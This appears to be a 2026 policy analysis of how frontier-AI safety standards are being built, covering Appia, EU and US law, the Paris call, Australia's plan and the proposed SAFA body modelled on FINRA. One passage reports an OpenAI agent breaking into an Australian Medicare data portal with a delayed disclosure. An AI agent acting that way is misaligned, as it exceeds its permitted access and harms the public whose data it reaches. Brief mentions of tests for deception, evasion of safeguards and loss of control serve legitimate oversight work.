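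Appia plans to divide its criteria into modules so that each company is assessed only on its own part of a product. For example, if a hospital bought a scheduling program built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would show that its model meets the criteria for models. The program's maker would use that evidence and add its own about the program, and the hospital would check only how it uses the program. This would spare small firms much repeated testing.

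Reusing evidence is riskier for dual-use capabilities, because they depend on the system the model runs in. If the program's maker lets the model run code and search the internet, the model may be able to do things it couldn't do in OpenAI's test. Appia's criteria would need to specify which changes make the earlier evidence out of date.

The 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with manufacturers such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, but not Anthropic or Meta. Some members have a commercial interest in more auditing. Nemko sells certification, and Armilla AI told the Linux Foundation that shared criteria would make AI systems easier to insure. Insurance could eventually matter a lot, since the nuclear operators' scheme worked partly because a plant's grade affected its premiums.

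Appia's director, Craig Shank, explained its purpose with examples about loans, schools and jobs, not pathogens or exploits. Its more immediate use may be for the White House accord of September 2026, which requires six companies to hire outside auditors. Those auditors could compare companies more fairly if they all used the same criteria. Of the six, only Google and OpenAI are initial members of Appia, so the other four would have to be persuaded to take part.

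Appia's specifications will be free to read, whereas ISO sells most of its standards. The Linux Foundation can also submit finished specifications to the committee above SC 42 for a vote, so Appia's could become international standards without being drafted again. OpenChain, the foundation's specification for managing open-source licences, took that route in 2020. A quick private draft followed by a vote of countries is attractive, but countries that see only the finished text have little chance to change it.

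### How a private standard becomes binding

All these documents are voluntary, but American law gives consensus standards an advantage over other private documents. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use them instead of government standards, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119 defines a consensus body by its openness, balance, due process and appeals. INCITS and SC 42 fit this definition, but the Forum almost certainly doesn't. A 2016 revision of the circular also lets agencies consider standards from other private groups.

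If Congress required tests of frontier models, the agency in charge would have to consider INCITS 594 before writing its own rules. The NSA could probably still keep its classified benchmark by arguing that no public standard would serve the purpose.

An agency makes a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. Companies then have to follow the standard as if the agency had written it. The Interior Department did this with the oil industry's drilling standards. Federal rules require the agency to name a particular edition, and later editions aren't binding until the agency amends its regulation. If an agency adopted a 2027 test of cyber capability and took three years to update its rule, developers in 2030 would still be legally required to run the 2027 test. This is another reason to keep the tests out of the main document.

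State law may give INCITS 594 some force sooner. Three states have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026). Meserole told the February panel that some states require developers to have a framework but don't specify its contents, leaving some of them for standards bodies to define. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind complained on the same panel that regulation already refers to standards that don't exist. Europe has the same problem because its harmonised standards are unfinished.

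California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't name INCITS or ISO or require developers to adopt any particular standard, but the state can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework. If OpenAI wrote INCITS 594 into its framework, the state could enforce that standard against it. A company that left the standard out would have to explain the omission to its customers.

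Other state measures deal with who checks AI systems. An early version of California's SB 813 let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Illinois has addressed outside verification in SB 315. These versions of the California bills would give legal standing to certifiers and auditors, which might use Appia's criteria, but not to the committees that write standards.

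Protection from lawsuits would be a much stronger incentive than anything INCITS can offer, but it could also encourage developers to choose the most lenient certifier. A state could prevent that by requiring every certifier to use the same test, but someone would have to write that test first.

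## The European code of practice and cooperation between governments

The European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had written the tests the law depends on. The Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act gave the European Commission's AI Office nine months to organise a code of practice that would fill in the details. The Commission is an unusual convener because it can also fine the developers it brings together.

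### Thirteen chairs

The AI Office opened the work on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting for nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. It left the drafting to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, who ran four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change.

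The process was fast partly because nobody voted. Participants could argue against a draft but could not formally appeal it, so the code isn't a consensus standard. The procedure also kept developers from writing the first draft. They had to persuade a professor to make changes, whereas they would have had votes on an American standards committee.

The developers had better opportunities to do that than most participants, because the chairs held separate workshops with them, while other groups relied mainly on large online meetings and written comments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave big technology companies privileged access. The Act itself lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". The workshops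 also had a practical purpose, since only the developers could explain what a proposed test would cost them.

The drafts became less demanding of developers in some respects. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and the third made assessing it optional. Civil society groups objected. But the change also suited people who wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophes, so it is weak evidence that the workshops changed the text.

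The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline and about three weeks before developers' duties took effect.

### Tests, tiers and reports

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models pose systemic risks. These developers have to assess at least four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

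Under the safety chapter, testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to draw out what the model can do, and they need enough computing power, staff and time. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter in biology, where few outside groups have the necessary skills.

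However, the code doesn't choose a task, a number of attempts or a pass mark, and it leaves thresholds to the developers. For each of the four risks, a developer must define tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, and justify the level of risk it accepts. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore both comply even though their levels for biology differ. The code does put some pressure on developers to fill gaps in their policies. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so the company has to set one in another document to meet the commitment it made by signing.

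Developers send the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a report with its test results and the reasons for releasing it. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if the summaries are needed to assess or reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

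The Future Society, a think tank that took part in the drafting, complained that the AI Office would receive important documents too late, when a model was already reaching the market, and that companies had too much control over their own tiers. The second complaint is more serious for a capability standard. Still, the AI Office now receives reports from competing developers on the same four risks, and could use them to propose common tiers in a later edition. The office planned to review the code at least every two years, which is acceptable for rules this general.

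### Who signed, and why

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, but signing alone doesn't prove this, since a company could sign the code and then ignore it. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission has also said that it may consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

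OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters, though Google warned that parts of the code might slow approvals or expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

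That month, Mistral also signed an open letter in which more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. It evidently saw no conflict between signing the code and supporting the delay.

Most of the leading American developers accepted the safety chapter, including xAI, which is not on the Frontier Model Forum's list of members. They probably accepted it partly because it asked for things they already did. All the big signatories had published safety frameworks before the code came out, and most of the new work was documenting their tests for a regulator.

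### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Before it can fine a company, it has to investigate, share its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence. Under another recent law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and took two years to issue a fine. An AI model would be several versions old by then. The power to demand documents and test models is more useful for capability standards, because the AI Office can use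 it while a model is still new.

An incident in Australia suggests that the code's reporting deadlines may not ensure prompt warnings to governments outside the EU. An OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI had signed the code, which allows five days for reporting a serious breach. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct consequences as minor, so the company might have argued that this breach didn't qualify. Under the code, such reports also go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to authorities within the EU, so the Australian government would have received a warning only if someone in Brussels had passed it on.

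### The late European standards

The Act treats the code as a stopgap until formal European standards exist. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, produce those standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has been working on standards for the Act's other main subject, "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices. The table compares the committee's work with the code.

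| | Code of practice | JTC 21's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose models | High-risk uses of AI |
| Who settles the text | Independent chairs | Committee members, then a vote of national standards bodies |
| Timing | Published ten weeks late, in July 2025 | Requested in May 2023; missed a deadline of April 2025 |
| Legal effect | A company can use it as evidence that it complies | Authorities presume that a company following them complies, once the EU has published the reference |

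The delay arose partly because the Commission made its request a year before the Act's text was final, so JTC 21 was working from a law that kept changing. JTC 21 had also hoped to borrow from SC 42, the international committee on AI, but many of SC 42's standards help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore had to write some documents from scratch, including one on quality management that did not reach public comment until October 2025.

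The standards' legal status slowed the work further. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the Commission has good reason to check drafts closely. The committee also depends on volunteers, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC assigned small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote. Some of the committee's experts objected that this sacrificed consensus for speed. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, mainly because the standards weren't ready.

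The comparison somewhat favors the code, because JTC 21 had to cover many products and write requirements precise enough for an inspector to check, while the chairs left the companies to set the hardest numbers. If the AI Office had asked them to agree on a single threshold for biological weapons, the code would very likely have missed its deadline by more than ten weeks. The committee's current request doesn't cover general-purpose models, so no European capability standard is about to replace the code.

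### The network of institutes

Governments outside the EU have been building their own testing institutes. Ten members, including the EU, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and CAISI's predecessor hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The UK AI Security Institute coordinates the network, which dropped "safety" from its name, as CAISI did, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

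The network's joint tests are the closest governments have come to checking whether their methods agree. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, answers in several languages, and made-up facts in its summaries of documents. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the part on cyber attacks, which looked at how choices such as the number of attempts affect a score.

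These exercises were a sensible start, but most covered subjects that are safe to discuss openly. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so the three institutes didn't need to ask a company for access. An unreleased model is harder to share, since each institute negotiates its own agreement with the developer and may not be allowed to show its results to the others. A joint biology test would add the problem of handling secret information.

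The British institute is the natural coordinator because of its staff, its budget and its published work on cyber attacks. It too depends on developers' goodwill, as Anthropic showed when it withheld Mythos 5.1 before release. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists among its aims collaborating on technical standards and exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges may do more than another declaration to make testing compatible, because much of the skill in drawing out a model's abilities is never written into protocols.

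### Three possible memberships

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that the institutes should work in several groups at once, because no single membership suits every standard. The paper rates three possible groups on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise. The first is the group that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024: the EU and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea.

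| Membership | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| The countries in ISO and IEC's committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

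Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and some examples are better than others. Incident plans are a good choice for cooperation between the United States and China, since each would want to know what the other will do if a model gets out of control, and neither has to reveal how capable its models are. The paper also notes that NIST had listed such plans among the topics ready for standards.

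Interpretability is a poor topic for the widest group to work on. The same NIST plan listed it among topics that still needed basic research, and a large committee with little expertise is badly suited to settling open scientific questions. The committee would do better to define terms and set rules for reporting test conditions, where wide agreement is valuable and the science is easier.

The low rating for the widest group's expertise also needs some qualification. The committee includes nearly all the countries in the other two groups, so the experts can attend, but they have no more votes than anyone else. The institutes could help by bringing the same test method to each group. This is the paper's main and good argument for involving them, though it assumes that the institutes agree with each other.

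The paper dates from 2024, when the American institute led the network. The paper's first group now looks less united. In 2026 the United States set its own cyber threshold in secret, and most of the movement towards common standards came from governments without a leading frontier developer.

### The Paris call

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also wanted UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Someone would first have to define the thresholds, and most of the countries best placed to do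 that were not among the signatories.

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought companies into the effort on 9 November, when about 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, met in Paris and by video and agreed on the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the American Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

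The governments have not published the same list. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list of countries is probably a mistake, because it exactly matches the countries whose leaders took part, as listed in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), and Japan has denied signing. Elbalad News reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary said Tokyo didn't want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version doesn't. These differences matter little in a declaration, but they would matter in a technical standard, where someone has to keep the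 official text.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods, especially for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and protocols. If they do, outsiders could for the first time compare models from several companies using figures meant for comparison. A standard format would be a useful start even before anyone agreed on the tests.

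Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which allows a company to carry on as before. They will follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so each country could still choose its own. The declaration has no deadline and doesn't name a convener, though it mentions a possible role for the network of institutes. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked the power to compel compliance, and BetaKit pointed out that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it.

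Google's absence from the Paris framework matters less in Europe, where it has already signed the more detailed code of practice. Meta has signed neither. The European Commission joined the September call but isn't on either list of Paris signatories, although it runs the only one of these schemes backed by fines. The Paris framework is supposed to build on existing ones. The obvious way to do that would be to start from the code's safety chapter and add the common tiers it lacks.

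Britain may try to take the work further. At the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The National reported that by December his government was talking about a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that he planned to outline his ideas at that month's G20 meeting in Florida. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place to seek wide agreement than the Paris meeting was. However, a coalition of the willing could easily end up with much the same members as the Paris call.

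### Australia's plan

The day after the Paris meeting, Australia announced that it would make safety rules for frontier developers compulsory. It plans to put them into law as the Australian AI Standards, which are legal duties despite the name. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six proposed duties. Any frontier developer that wanted to operate in Australia would have to:

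- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of its models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Australia's AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, would assess the models. The government was still writing the bills when Albanese announced the plan, according to Mayger (2026) in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. The government had not decided what counts as a frontier company, a serious risk or a rapid report.

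The Medicare breach prompted much of this. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review of the incident, including that officials consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The review and a parliamentary committee also raised the idea of limiting how regulators could use information that a company discloses voluntarily. Albanese's announcement did not mention such limits. Without them, the new penalties could discourage voluntary disclosure.

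The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models. The question is fair, since CAISI has had trouble competing with private salaries. Australia could avoid part of the problem by using other countries' tests.

Five of the six duties have close counterparts in the European code, so developers could probably send much the same documents to Brussels and Canberra. But if Australia defines a frontier company by revenue or capability, while Europe uses the amount of computation used in training, a small company with a model that is very good at hacking might have duties under one system and none under the other.

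### Accepting another country's tests

Chemical regulators faced a similar problem. In 1981 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept each other's safety data. If a laboratory tests a chemical according to the OECD's published methods and rules on laboratory practice, regulators in the other member countries must accept the results as data for their own assessments. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

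The same division would suit dual-use capabilities. The British institute could run its network attack 80 times on a new model, and regulators in Canberra and Brussels could use the success rate and set their own pass marks. Without such an agreement, five governments that each ran 80 attempts at up to 100 million tokens could use 40 billion tokens in total, and would probably get slightly different success rates.

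A regulator can accept a test from abroad only if it knows how the tester ran it and trusts that the developer did not influence the result. The network of institutes could write the method and check each member's work, much as OECD countries inspect laboratories. Developers would also have to let the institutes share their results. The NSA's benchmark would be hard to include in such a scheme because it is classified, though Australia, Britain and Canada might see the method as close intelligence partners of the United States.

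## The brokers' regulator as a model, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

American stockbrokers have policed one another under government supervision since 1939. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the brokers' regulator, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as a model for frontier AI. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, but a federal agency can overrule it. The developers' version, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would begin with no agency overseeing it.

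### How FINRA works

The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed brokers to form associations that could discipline their members, as long as the associations registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

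Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to the brokers' regulator. Membership was optional at first, but the 1938 act let NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that brokers gave each other on new shares, so a firm that sold new shares could hardly afford to stay out. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. Its budget is more than $1 billion a year, about a hundred times what Congress gives CAISI. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry governors on its board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, so the large firms can't take them all. The public majority is less independent than it sounds, because a former brokerage executive can count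 as a public governor soon after leaving the industry.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's own body, handles daily regulation, but public officials can correct its rules and punishments. It has to send proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they fit the securities laws. Some routine rules take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a broker. The broker can then appeal within FINRA, next to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

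### The missing odd eighths

That supervision failed for years in the 1990s. NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded there. Each dealer posted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers in similar stocks on other American exchanges used all the eighths. Without odd eighths, the spread between the buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents, when it might have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them would lose at least $250 to the spread instead of $125. Christie and Schultz could not find an innocent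 explanation, and suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting odd eighths much more often, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The Justice Department later sued 24 firms, which settled.

In August 1996 the SEC censured NASD. It found that dealers had harassed colleagues who offered better prices. It also found that NASD, over which the dealers had great influence, had known of the pricing convention for years without properly investigating it. NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. It agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision and to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry. It had already moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary. From January 1997, new SEC rules made dealers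 display their customers' offers when those beat their own. A study by Christie, Schultz and three colleagues found that spreads then fell by about 30%.

NASD had better information than the two economists, who used ordinary records of price quotations. Publishing the data therefore contributed more to the discovery than having experts inside the regulator. An AI standards body that kept its scores secret would make a similar discovery by outsiders impossible. If it published a score for every model, an outsider might notice that many results fell just below the level at which extra safeguards were required and hardly any fell just above it.

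The SEC's role was different. Christie and Schultz could embarrass the dealers, but only the SEC could make NASD change its board.

### Low fines and a constitutional challenge

Some critics still consider FINRA too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA has also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors, but it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has some interest in finding bad ones, but Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss because he used to set the punishments.

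FINRA also faces a legal challenge to its power to punish. In 2023 it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, through a fast-track hearing. Alpine argued that the Constitution doesn't let Congress give government power to a private body without enough supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm would otherwise go out of business before the review. The court did not strike down the rest of FINRA's powers. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025, which left the wider question to the lower courts.

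The case matters for AI because a ban on releasing a model is a little like an expulsion. If Congress gave a private body the power to impose such bans, it would probably need to let an agency review each one before it took effect, and the agency would need staff who understood the tests. A voluntary body largely avoids this problem because it uses no government power.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that the United States should set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract excellent engineers and pay for computing power.

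The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A model that reached the threshold would be "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biology and other dangerous areas, as well as whether the model deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security matters.

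Reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the method had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would first consult developers when writing tests, then later write its own and keep them hidden. It might replace outdated tests every quarter. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed great enough, though this kind of cooperation carries the most risk under competition law.

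In an interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said independent members should make up most of the board, and mentioned winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

The quarterly schedule is one of the plan's best features. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute has estimated, the length of cyber tasks models can do would grow by about 56% in a quarter. A tester could keep up with that far more easily than a formal standards committee could. But the workload would be heavy. If five developers each submitted four models a year for the full 30 days, the body would have 600 days of reviews each year, so it would often have two under way at once.

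The plan is much vaguer about how a voluntary review would become compulsory. Hassabis doesn't set a date for the change or name who would decide that the tests were good enough. The companies paying for the body would have some reason to keep finding faults in the tests. Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, with independent audits.

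The definition of a frontier model could also exclude some dangerous models. Hassabis wants the benchmarks to keep pace with AI, so a dangerous model could drop out of the frontier class just because newer ones were better, as it could under the White House framework. The body would need a fixed threshold for each danger as well as a moving one for the leading models.

### An aviation agency or an atomic agency

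The heads of the other two companies had different models in mind. The table compares the three plans, based mainly on Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FINRA, for brokers | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for aircraft | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for nuclear material |
| Who runs it | An industry-funded private body under federal oversight | A federal agency | An international forum led by the United States |
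| Main power | Voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of US deployment | Blocking a release, from the first day | Certifying countries, companies and standards, with access to frontier models and markets as the reward |

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the strictest system of the three. His plan avoids the wait for a voluntary body to become compulsory, but it needs an act of Congress and might still leave officials dependent on industry. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work because they know the designs best. Congress tightened the rules on this practice in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. An AI agency modeled on the FAA would therefore need its own test staff from the start.

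Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the international problem most directly. But an AI inspector has nothing as definite to measure as the fuel rods and uranium that IAEA inspectors can count and weigh. The reward Altman proposed for compliance would also lose value if countries could get a model almost as good elsewhere. Kahn's July article describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as nearly equal to OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

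Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed, and that its certification should be proportionate to the risk and able to change quickly (The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*).

Amodei still wanted the government involved after his company joined the plan for a private body. On 30 November he called for compulsory risk assessments before companies train or deploy powerful models, and for government-approved tests and outside audits that could stop a deployment, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. He probably sees SAFA as a stopgap or a supplement, which is consistent with wanting government involvement, but lawmakers who dislike regulation could cite a working private body as a reason not to create a public one.

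### How the government dropped out

The supervised version drew early support. Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI and has generally opposed regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Three days after the essay came out, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that proposal, the SEC would oversee the new body, as it does FINRA.

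Kahn explains the choice by saying that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, which isn't quite right. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders, and the federal energy regulator supervises one that writes reliability standards for the power grid. Each of the three agencies has authority only over its own industry. The securities laws don't cover the release of an AI model, so only Congress could have given the SEC the kind of power over developers that it has over brokers. The White House could still have asked the SEC to advise a voluntary body.

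A draft executive order to create the body failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A fuller account by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations may be true, since officials who already disliked the order could cite opposition from the heads of two of the most important companies in AI. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards within the industry before it acted further.

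The developers had been preparing for that. On 14 September, etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported that their working group had met several times since July and that Altman had said the leading companies would have to create a safety standards body even without government support. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

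On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the plan was called SAFA and that the three companies meant to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, "without government oversight". The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and most later articles about SAFA repeat it, so they add little evidence. OpenAI has confirmed the joint project, so its existence is fairly certain, but its name, functions and candidates for its top jobs are less certain.

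SAFA was probably still a plan in early December 2026. One news aggregator has described it as already launched, but neither the companies nor any established news outlet appears to have confirmed that by then.

Federal supervision could return. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new AI policy task force (The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026)). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows better than most officials how an agency supervises FINRA. But he would need Trump's support to revive the order, and Trump has said the AI industry could "self police".

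### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the planners have given SAFA four functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The third function could be the most useful for capability standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised stricter safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, but their levels don't match. Working out how to keep both promises would force the companies to compare their levels and might lead them to a common one. But SAFA could also end up only checking that each company follows its own policy.

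The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want SAFA's tests to supplement CAISI's. That makes sense for expensive work that needs no secret information, such as running a network attack 80 times. CAISI could then concentrate on tests that require classified knowledge of weapons. But if the two bodies tested the same skill with different budgets and got different results, a developer could quote the better one. The two bodies would need to agree beforehand on a method and on which result would count if theirs differed.

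SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its membership rules are still undecided. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under SAFA's standards if they became capable enough.

This is narrower than Hassabis's plan, which covered open models from the start. He told Axios in July that within 18 months open models could have today's cyber capabilities and pose much more serious biological and nuclear threats. If he is right, SAFA would start by testing models that their developers can still withdraw, and would leave out some open models that nobody can withdraw after release.

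Possible chief executives or chairs include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The list also includes Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 adds that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list, so the list is a poor guide to who will run SAFA.

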